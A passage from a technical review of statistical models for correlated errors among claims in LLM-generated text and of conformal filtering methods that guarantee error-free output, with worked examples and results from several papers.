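| The same, plus links between documents | 0.83 | 0.11 |

The gain came from letting a document retrieved for one claim serve as evidence for or against another. The probability model alone wasn't enough, since the first version did no better than a plain prompt. Links between documents added nothing, mostly because the documents agreed with one another. With Google results instead of Wikipedia, the advantage nearly vanished. The second version had an F1 of 0.83 and an error of 0.16, compared with 0.82 and 0.14 for FActScore's prompt.

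None of the versions links one claim directly to another. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same graph to rewrite faulty answers and doesn't add such links either. Its example has five claims, eight documents and 19 links, each between a claim and a document. So if a biography says that someone was born in Zurich and also that she was born in Switzerland, the model has no factor to represent that the first claim implies the second.

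Still, two claims that share a document are indirectly dependent, and a joint distribution could give the all-correct probability directly. The program would set every claim to true, add up the weights over all combinations of documents, and divide by Z. Marinescu and colleagues report only each claim's probability and summaries of those probabilities.

The printed weights would need a small repair first. A false document should be uninformative, so the two weights for that case should add up to 1, but they add up to 2p. As a result, every strong link makes the document look less reliable, even when it supports the claim. Suppose the only evidence is a document that starts with a probability of 0.99 and supports claims with p = 0.9. If it supports one claim, that claim gets a probability of 0.89, but if it supports ten, each gets only 0.59. The program would still label all ten claims as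 supported, because each is above 0.5, but the product of their probabilities would be about 0.005. Putting 0.5 in the last two rows of the table fixes this.

With that repair, suppose a document is 60% likely to be reliable and supports two claims with p = 0.9. Each claim is true with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Both are true with probability 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.5² ≈ 0.59, while multiplying their individual probabilities gives 0.55. If the document is 99% likely to be reliable, the joint probability and the product are almost the same.

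This dependence comes from doubt about the evidence, rather than from gaps in a model's knowledge of a subject or from one mistake leading to others. Good evidence may make those other kinds of dependence matter less, because a claim whose probability is close to 0 or 1 can vary little with its neighbours. The program leaves the probability at 0.5 for claims that no document settles and treats their errors as independent, although shared gaps in knowledge probably matter most for these claims.

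### A hidden level of knowledge

A full model of correlated claim errors must describe how the errors arise, or at least how often they occur together. The simplest candidate gives each passage a hidden reliability Q, which represents how accurate the language model is on the topic. If Q follows a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, the number of true claims follows a beta-binomial distribution.

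It has two parameters, α and β. The average reliability is α / (α + β), and the correlation between any two claims is 1 / (α + β + 1). The probability that all n claims are true is

[α / (α + β)] × [(α + 1) / (α + β + 1)] × … × [(α + n − 1) / (α + β + n − 1)].

Each factor is the chance that the next claim is true after an unbroken run of true ones, so the factors rise towards 1.

Fitting this model requires many checked passages, but only the number of true and false claims in each, not their order. In the earlier example with familiar and unfamiliar subjects, one biography in ten was about an unfamiliar person. A researcher who checked 100 biographies with twenty claims each would have 2,000 labels but only about ten biographies of unfamiliar people, which cause most of the clustering.

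If a beta-binomial model fails, the likely cause is the shape of its curve. The earlier example had an average of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.30. A beta-binomial with the same two values gives a 0.75 probability that twenty claims are all correct, very close to the true 0.74. For 100 claims, it gives 0.63, while the true figure is 0.33. The beta curve puts many topics at almost perfect reliability, whereas in the example even familiar subjects have a 1% error rate. The difference would hardly show in passages of twenty claims, so a model fitted to short answers could be badly wrong about long ones.

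The basic version also treats all claims in a passage alike. A more useful version would start from each claim's confidence score and let the hidden topic variable raise or lower all the scores together. Its parameters would describe the residual dependence for one scorer, so a researcher would have to refit them for another.

### A chain of claims

The earlier snowballing example was a Markov chain, in which each claim's error rate depends only on whether the previous claim was false. Its parameters are the first claim's error rate e₁, a rate a after a true claim and a rate b after a false one. The all-correct probability is

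(1 − e₁) × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹.

To fit the chain, a researcher labels the claims in order as true or false and counts how often each kind follows the other or itself. The passages also have to be a fair sample. Sadi and colleagues had two annotators count the errors after the first wrong fact in a response, which is close to the data required. But out of 600 responses, they started with the 128 in which a wrong fact was followed by at least one claim that built on it. Estimating b from those responses would make snowballing look far more common than it is. Their main measure, whether a response has any later error, also doesn't show where the errors fall.

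A fitted chain can also suggest snowballing when the errors have another cause. In the earlier invented example of easy and hard topics, with error rates of 10% and 70%, there is no snowballing, but the pooled pairs give a = 0.25 and b = 0.625. For ten claims, the fitted chain gives an all-correct probability of 0.6 × 0.75⁹ ≈ 0.05. The true figure is about 0.17, because an easy topic stays easy for the whole passage, while the chain bases each claim's error probability only on whether the previous claim was correct.

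One way to tell the causes apart is to have the language model write several passages on each topic. If it lacks knowledge of a topic, errors should be common in all its passages on that topic. If early errors lead to later ones, the passages should differ, with many errors in those that happened to go wrong early and few in the rest. A statistical model could then include both a topic variable and a chain, but estimating them separately would require even more checked text.

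### Copulas

A copula is a function that joins separate marginal probabilities into a joint distribution. It is attractive here because the claim scores can stay exactly as they are, and the copula supplies only the dependence. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a Gaussian copula for the errors of different language models that answer the same question. In its simplest form, model j has a hidden value

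Zⱼ = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξⱼ,

where U and ξⱼ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. All the models share U, which represents the difficulty of the question, while ξⱼ belongs to model j alone. The model makes an error if Zⱼ falls below a threshold chosen to give it the right error rate.

For a passage, j would index the claims, U would represent how well the model knows the topic, and each claim's confidence score would set its threshold. The only new parameter is ρ. If twenty claims each have a confidence of 0.95 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that all are correct is about 0.66, compared with 0.36 under independence. The correlation between errors is only 0.20 in this case, because ρ is the correlation between the hidden values rather than between the errors. A researcher who measured a correlation of 0.20 between errors and used it as ρ would underestimate the dependence.

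Fitting a copula across models is easier than fitting one within passages. When nine models answer 1,000 questions, there are 1,000 observations of every pair of models. But the seventh claim in one biography doesn't correspond to the seventh claim in another, so a researcher can't estimate a separate correlation for each of the 190 pairs in a 20-claim passage. They would have to assume some structure, such as one ρ for all pairs, or a higher value for claims in the same sentence or about the same part of someone's life. Fitting the copula would require confidence scores and labels for every claim in a large set of passages, and the scores would have to be calibrated first. Otherwise ρ would partly compensate for scores that are too high or too low.

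The main danger is again in the rare passages where many claims fail together. Copulas with the same pairwise correlation can imply different rates of such passages, and a researcher will have few examples with which to choose between the copulas. Kasa, Kasa and Gupta (2026) faced a version of this problem in *CopRoute*, where they chose which language models to try on a question so that at least one would get it right. They compared several ways of ranking the models from past failures. On average, ranking with a Gaussian copula took 1.97 more calls to models than ranking by counts of which models had failed together. A Student-t copula, which makes extreme joint failures more common, took 1.77 more. With 100 models to choose from, the Student-t version needed about 0.7 fewer calls than counting, so Kasa and colleagues suggest that richer statistical models become useful when there is enough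 data for the number of language models.

They also tried adjusting the estimated chance that every model in a group fails, based on how often the whole group had failed before. This made no difference in 12 of 20 comparisons. Whole groups of models rarely fail together, so the adjustment rested on very few cases. Estimating the chance that most of a biography is false would be difficult for the same reason if such biographies are rare.

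No one appears to have published a copula or beta-binomial model fitted to the errors among claims within one passage. Turkmen and colleagues mention two uses of copulas, both from 2025, that come closer to this than their own. One models how a single language model refuses requests, and the other estimates confidence by simulating answers whose correctness is dependent. As described there, neither involves splitting a long answer into claims.

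## Document-level guarantees without a model of dependence

An editor who is willing to delete doubtful claims can use conformal filtering, which removes every claim whose confidence score is at or below a cutoff. The editor sets the cutoff using passages that someone has already checked, so that a chosen share of filtered passages, such as 90%, will contain no errors. This guarantee holds however the errors within a passage depend on one another, so the editor doesn't need a joint model of them.

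### The lowest safe cutoff

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method as an application of conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives the output of almost any model a known error rate. The claim scores don't have to be calibrated, but the filter deletes less of the text if true claims usually score higher than false ones.

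Suppose a checker has labelled the five claims in a short biography of a violinist:

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She was a violinist | 0.97 | Yes |
| She was born in Zurich | 0.90 | Yes |
| She studied in Vienna | 0.74 | No |
| She taught in Basel | 0.70 | Yes |
| She won a national prize | 0.35 | No |

A cutoff of 0.74 removes the Vienna claim and everything below it, including the true claim about Basel, and leaves two true claims. Any lower cutoff would keep the false Vienna claim, so 0.74 is the lowest safe cutoff for this biography. The lowest safe cutoff is always the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if the passage has no false claims.

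Suppose an editor has 99 checked biographies and will accept errors in 10% of the filtered ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the lowest safe cutoff for each of the 99 biographies.
2. Sort these 99 numbers from lowest to highest.
3. Take the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
4. In every new biography, delete each claim that scores at or below that number.

If the 90th number is 0.83, the violinist's biography keeps its first two claims. With n checked passages and an error rate of α, the position in the sorted list is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 10% error rate therefore needs at least nine checked passages. With fewer, the position is past the end of the list, and the editor has to delete every claim to be safe.

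### Each passage becomes one number

If the new biography was produced in the same way as the 99 checked ones, its lowest safe cutoff is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places when all 100 cutoffs are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case it is no higher than the editor's cutoff, so the filter removes every false claim. Ties can only raise this chance. Mohri and Hashimoto prove that, without ties, the chance of an error-free result is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or between 0.90 and 0.91 here.

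The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the 100 biographies were equally likely to come in any order. It doesn't assume anything about how claims within a passage depend on each other, such as whether an error about the birthplace makes an error about the school more likely, because it reduces each passage to one number and compares only those numbers. Shared ignorance, snowballing and contradictory dates can all change a passage's number, but they don't affect the argument about ranks.

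Dependence does affect how much text survives. Take biographies with twenty claims, of which 95% are true on average, and suppose the scores are useless random numbers between 0 and 1. With plenty of checked biographies and a 10% error rate, the filter would keep these shares of the claims:

| How the errors fall | Claims kept |
|---|---|
| Five biographies in 100 are wrong throughout, the rest are perfect | 100% |
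| Shared cause (99% of claims true on familiar subjects, 59% on unfamiliar ones) | 15% |
| Independent errors | 10.5% |
| Exactly one false claim in every biography | 10% |

In the first row, 95% of the biographies are free of errors, so the filter can leave all of them unchanged. In the last row, every biography contains an error, and with random scores the filter must delete nine tenths of the text to remove it nine times in ten. Useful scores would raise the three lower figures. When errors cluster, more passages are error-free to begin with, so the filter can meet the guarantee by deleting less text.

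The 90% is also an average over the sets of passages the editor might have checked. With 99 passages in the set, the true success rate of the resulting cutoff has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so it could easily be 87% or 93%.

### Results with GPT-4 in 2024

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd-workers' labels. They scored each claim by how many of five new answers also contained it, and used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties.

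| Task | Fully correct before | Fully correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 30% | 80% |
| Questions from Google users | 78% | 93% |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | 95% |

The biographies lost about half of their claims, but the remaining text was often still useful. A biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept details of his newspaper career, books and teaching. A biography of the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore shrank to two sentences.

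To test the guarantee, Mohri and Hashimoto split each dataset in half 1,000 times, set the cutoff on one half and measured errors on the other. On average the results matched the targets closely, but results from individual splits varied, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Part of that variation comes from testing on only 25 passages at a time.

### What the 90% applies to

The guarantee covers the filtered text, so it is not a confidence score for the original passage. An empty passage counts as error-free, so a filter can meet any target by deleting enough claims. If more than one in ten checked passages contains a false claim with the highest possible score, the filter must delete every claim to meet a 10% error target. This can happen when the score measures agreement among a model's answers, because models repeat some falsehoods in almost every answer.

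The proof also assumes that the checker's labels are correct. One wrong label can change a passage's safe cutoff a lot, because a single claim sets it. If the checker wrongly rejects a true claim that scored 0.99, the passage's safe cutoff becomes 0.99.

After filtering, GPT-4 turns the remaining claims back into prose, and the proof assumes that this step neither adds nor removes a claim. The rewritten text could still mislead readers, for example by describing two people who share a name as one person.

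The 90% is an average over passages, and the rate can differ greatly between kinds of passage. In the shared-cause row of the table above, the filter would leave 97% of biographies of familiar people free of errors, but only 27% of those of unfamiliar people. Useful scores would narrow this gap, because claims about unfamiliar people would tend to score lower and the filter would delete more of them, but they may not close it. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) reports that filtered answers were substantially less likely to be correct when their subjects were probably rare in the model's training text.

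Finally, the method treats a filtered passage with one false claim as just as bad as one with ten. An editor with time to fix two errors would want a different guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto offer a version that guarantees a minimum fraction of true claims, though they found that it gained little in practice. Cherian and colleagues' more general method can limit any measure of harm that is zero for an empty answer and never rises when the filter removes a claim. The number of false claims meets both conditions, so an editor could ask that 90% of passages contain at most two errors each. The total importance of the false claims also meets them, and limiting it would suit a dosage leaflet.

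### Guarantees for groups of passages

A guarantee for every passage would be better than one that holds only on average, but it requires strong assumptions about the data. Researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that hold within groups.

In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2025) had two small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, write biographies of 8,541 people whose names came up in Google searches. They used facts from Wikidata, such as a person's sex, to define 77 overlapping groups. Standard conformal filtering hit its target almost exactly over all the biographies, but within groups the share of error-free biographies missed the target by an average of up to 10 percentage points, depending on the model, the scores and the target.

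One of Liu and Wu's remedies starts from the ordinary cutoff and finds the group furthest from the target, giving larger groups more weight. It then recalculates the cutoff using only the checked passages in that group, and repeats these steps until the results stop improving. Another predicts each passage's lowest safe cutoff from its claim scores and group memberships. Both remedies reduced the groups' average distance from the target for both models and all three kinds of score tested.

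The claim scores had the same problem. After a standard recalibration, the typical error of Llama's agreement scores was about 1.5 percentage points over all claims but 24 points in the worst group. Including group membership in the recalibration reduced the worst case to about 8 points. The worst of 77 groups will look bad partly by chance, but a difference this large suggests scores can be calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about particular kinds of people.

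These methods protect only the groups someone thinks to define. The group that matters most for error clustering is probably people the model has learned little about, and no database lists them. An editor would need a proxy, such as page views for the person's Wikipedia article.

### Letting the error rate vary

To limit the loss of text, Cherian and colleagues aim to keep at least 70% of the claims and then report how likely the remaining text is to be error-free, rather than fixing the error rate and accepting whatever text is left. For the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", a 90% guarantee removed nearly all of GPT-3.5's answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it.

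Cherian and colleagues prove that the reported probabilities are calibrated within groups of prompts and ranges of probability that the user chooses in advance. On medical questions, these probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed frequencies well.

Such a number comes close to the passage-level score a careful reader would want, because it estimates the probability that all of the text the reader sees is correct, without assuming that errors are independent. But it can't make a weak answer reliable. A patient who learns that an answer has a 63% chance of being free of errors still has to decide whether to rely on it, and a hospital may need a fixed 95%.

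They also trained a better claim score by combining four existing ones, aiming to keep as much text as possible under the guarantee. At a fixed error rate of 10%, the filter kept 39% of the claims on average with this score, compared with 24% using agreement alone. The guarantee is equally valid for both scores, so the only benefit of a better score is that the filter keeps more text.

### Keeping the steps that other steps need

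Filtering claims one at a time can ruin a mathematical solution by deleting a step that later steps rely on. Rubin-Toles and colleagues prevent this with a deducibility graph, in which arrows run from each step to the steps that depend on it. They used GPT-4o to generate the graphs.

Their filter gives each step a risk score, which is high when few of the model's other answers contain the step. For any risk limit, it removes the steps above the limit and then any step that relies on a removed step. In the algebra problem about points on a line, the equation that sets two slopes equal can stay only if both slopes stay. Raising the limit gradually produces a series of progressively larger partial solutions, each of which includes everything its steps need.

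As before, the researcher finds how far the limit can rise for each checked solution before a partial solution contains a false or unsupported step, then ranks these limits to choose the one to use on new problems. The guarantee that at least 1 − α of the results will be coherent requires exchangeable problems but not accurate graphs, although poor graphs can make the filter delete more than necessary.

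On competition mathematics, the method kept close to 80% of the claims when 90% of the results were coherent and correct, and nearly 90% of the claims when 85% were. It kept half of the claims in GPT-4's biographies, but those were harder to filter. About 72% of the original mathematics solutions were already right, compared with 30% or fewer of the biographies.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also gave the filtered solutions back to the model with the original problem and asked it to fill in the gaps. The table shows how often the new solutions contained errors:

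| Error rate set for the filter | No filtered solution given | Steps filtered with the graph | Steps filtered singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 28% | 11% | 17% |
| 15% | 28% | 14% | 19% |

Both filters gave the model a second attempt, so the difference between the last two columns comes from which steps the model had to work with. The graph helped at every setting, but the large gap in the first row is not typical. At the looser settings, the gap is five or six points.

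The same approach failed on biographies. Rubin-Toles and colleagues obtained graphs that were "nonsensical" and contained cycles, in which two claims each depend on the other. This isn't surprising, because the biographies have little of the structure that the graphs are meant to record. For example, a person's birthplace doesn't follow from their school, or the other way round.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues criticise Mohri and Hashimoto's earlier filter for assuming that claims are independent, by which they mean that each claim can be judged without reference to the others. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof doesn't require statistical independence, so their guarantee holds for biographies even when errors cluster. It also holds for mathematical solutions, but it covers only the truth of each surviving step, and those steps may no longer form an argument.

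### Trained scores and scientific text

Even with the graph, the original agreement scores can lead the filter to remove up to 60% of true claims when the error rate is below 10%, according to *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*. The paper replaces these scores with one trained on about 30 features of each step, such as its position and how many other steps connect to it. Training uses a smooth version of the filter, but the final filtering uses the original version, so the guarantee still applies.

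Agreement alone can fail when a correct solution uses an uncommon method. In one example, a model correctly solved a problem in 12 steps using Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. The model rarely used that method in its other attempts, so key steps had an agreement score of zero and the old filter deleted the whole solution. Filtering with the trained score kept nine of the 12 steps.

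The headline result is a 141% increase in the number of claims kept at a 3% error rate, from 0.73 to 1.76 claims per problem. That is out of about 7.3 claims, so most of the solution is still missing. The share of correct results also fell slightly short of the target at that setting. On the mathematics problems, the trained score met its target only for error rates from 5% to 8%, where it kept 60% to 105% more claims than the old score. There were only 202 problems, and 81% of the solutions had no errors, so there were few mistakes to use in setting a strict limit.

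In *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026) extend the graph method to scientific text and have the model rewrite steps that break physical laws. Their evidence is weak because some of their numbers conflict. For example, they report accuracy on mechanics problems as 52.3% in the text and 54.4% in the table.

### Multiplying scores without trusting the product

A single cutoff does not account for how many claims a passage contains. If every claim scores 0.95, the cutoff keeps all of them or none, whether there are five or fifty. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore returns to multiplying claim scores. Its method, MACI, sorts claims from highest to lowest score and keeps adding them while the running product of their scores stays at or above a cutoff.

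For the violinist, the running products are 0.97, 0.87, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.16, so a cutoff of 0.80 keeps the first two claims. If the scores were accurate and the errors independent, each running product would be the probability that all the claims so far are true, and the claims kept by this cutoff would have at least an 80% chance of being error-free. MACI relies on neither assumption because it finds the cutoff from checked passages, as Mohri and Hashimoto do, but using a product for each passage instead of a single score.

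The shared-cause example shows what this step corrects. Every claim scores 0.95, and the editor wants 80% of filtered biographies to be free of errors. Assuming independence, the editor would keep four claims, because 0.95⁴ is 0.81 and 0.95⁵ is 0.77. But eleven claims are all true with probability

0.9 × 0.99¹¹ + 0.1 × 0.59¹¹ ≈ 0.81,

so the editor could keep eleven. Checked passages would lead to a cutoff of about 0.57 instead of 0.80. The dependence is still there, and nobody has modelled it, but the cutoff has moved to allow for it. If the scores were too high, the cutoff would move up instead.

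Noh and colleagues assume independence in one part of their theory, where they show that the product rule keeps the most claims if each score is exactly right and the errors have no residual dependence. The proof of the guarantee doesn't use this assumption and requires only that the passages be exchangeable. When errors are dependent, MACI may keep fewer claims than some other rule could, but its error rate stays on target.

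In practice, MACI averages the scores of three models, with weights chosen to reject as many false claims as possible, and sets a separate cutoff for each group of passages. Noh and colleagues tested it on 2,000 answers from each of three datasets, using 1,500 to set the cutoffs and 500 as the test. The table gives retention, the average share of claims that survived, with a 10% error rate:

| Dataset | Single cutoff (Mohri and Hashimoto) | Cherian and colleagues, fixed error rate | MACI |
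|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Biographies | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| Experts' questions | 13% | 17% | 15% |

Coverage, the share of filtered answers with no errors, was within a point of the 90% target in every case but one. The exception was the method of Cherian and colleagues, which reached only 85% on the experts' questions, so its 17% retention there isn't a fair comparison. With an error rate of 20%, MACI kept 71%, 43% and 45% of the claims in the three datasets.

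Separate cutoffs also made coverage more even. With one cutoff for all biographies and a target of 80%, coverage was 74% for the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 85% for those with the most. One would expect this gap if a model is less accurate about obscure people.

The single cutoff did far worse here than in the original study, where it kept about half of the biography claims at a 20% error rate. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, wrote these biographies, which had about 27 claims each. It also labelled the claims, and any high-scoring true claims it wrongly marked as false would raise the cutoff.

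It is less clear how much of MACI's advantage comes from multiplying scores. The three models aren't the main reason for the advantage. On medical questions, MACI kept 41% to 52% of the claims with the three models, depending on the group, and 36% to 49% with only the agreement scores that the other methods use. A version that averages the scores instead of multiplying them kept 36% to 52%, so multiplication may matter less than using several claims together and setting a separate cutoff for each group.

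An appendix to the MACI paper also describes the software differently from the main text. In the appendix, the program multiplies 1 − p instead of p and starts with the least trusted claims. The guarantee holds for either rule as long as a stricter cutoff never adds a claim, but the argument that MACI keeps the most claims applies only to the rule that multiplies p.

Noh and colleagues also tested whether the scoring models should see each claim alone or the whole list. Retention hardly changed. With a 10% error rate, it was 52%, 46% and 41% in three groups of medical answers when the models scored claims separately, and 52%, 47% and 38% when they scored claims together. Noh and colleagues conclude that treating claims as independent is a workable approximation.

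The experiment doesn't show whether the errors are independent. It compares two ways of scoring each claim, and MACI multiplies the scores in both. A model that reads the whole list might give every claim the same score as the other method does, even if the errors always came in clusters. The cutoff is also set separately for each version, so both would reach the target coverage whether or not the errors were independent. A test of independence would compare the product of calibrated scores with the share of answers that are entirely correct.

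The assumption that the guarantee does need, that new answers resemble the checked ones, is easier to break. Noh and colleagues set MACI's cutoffs on medical answers that seemed mostly accurate, then applied them to answers that seemed more prone to error. With a 90% target, coverage fell to between 82% and 88%, and with an 80% target it fell as low as 65%. Resampling the checked answers to resemble the new ones restored coverage to between 89% and 94% for the 90% target, but it cut retention from 57% to 35% in one group and from 55% to 27% in another. Resampling also requires a sample of the new answers, which an editor may not have when people start asking about a different subject.
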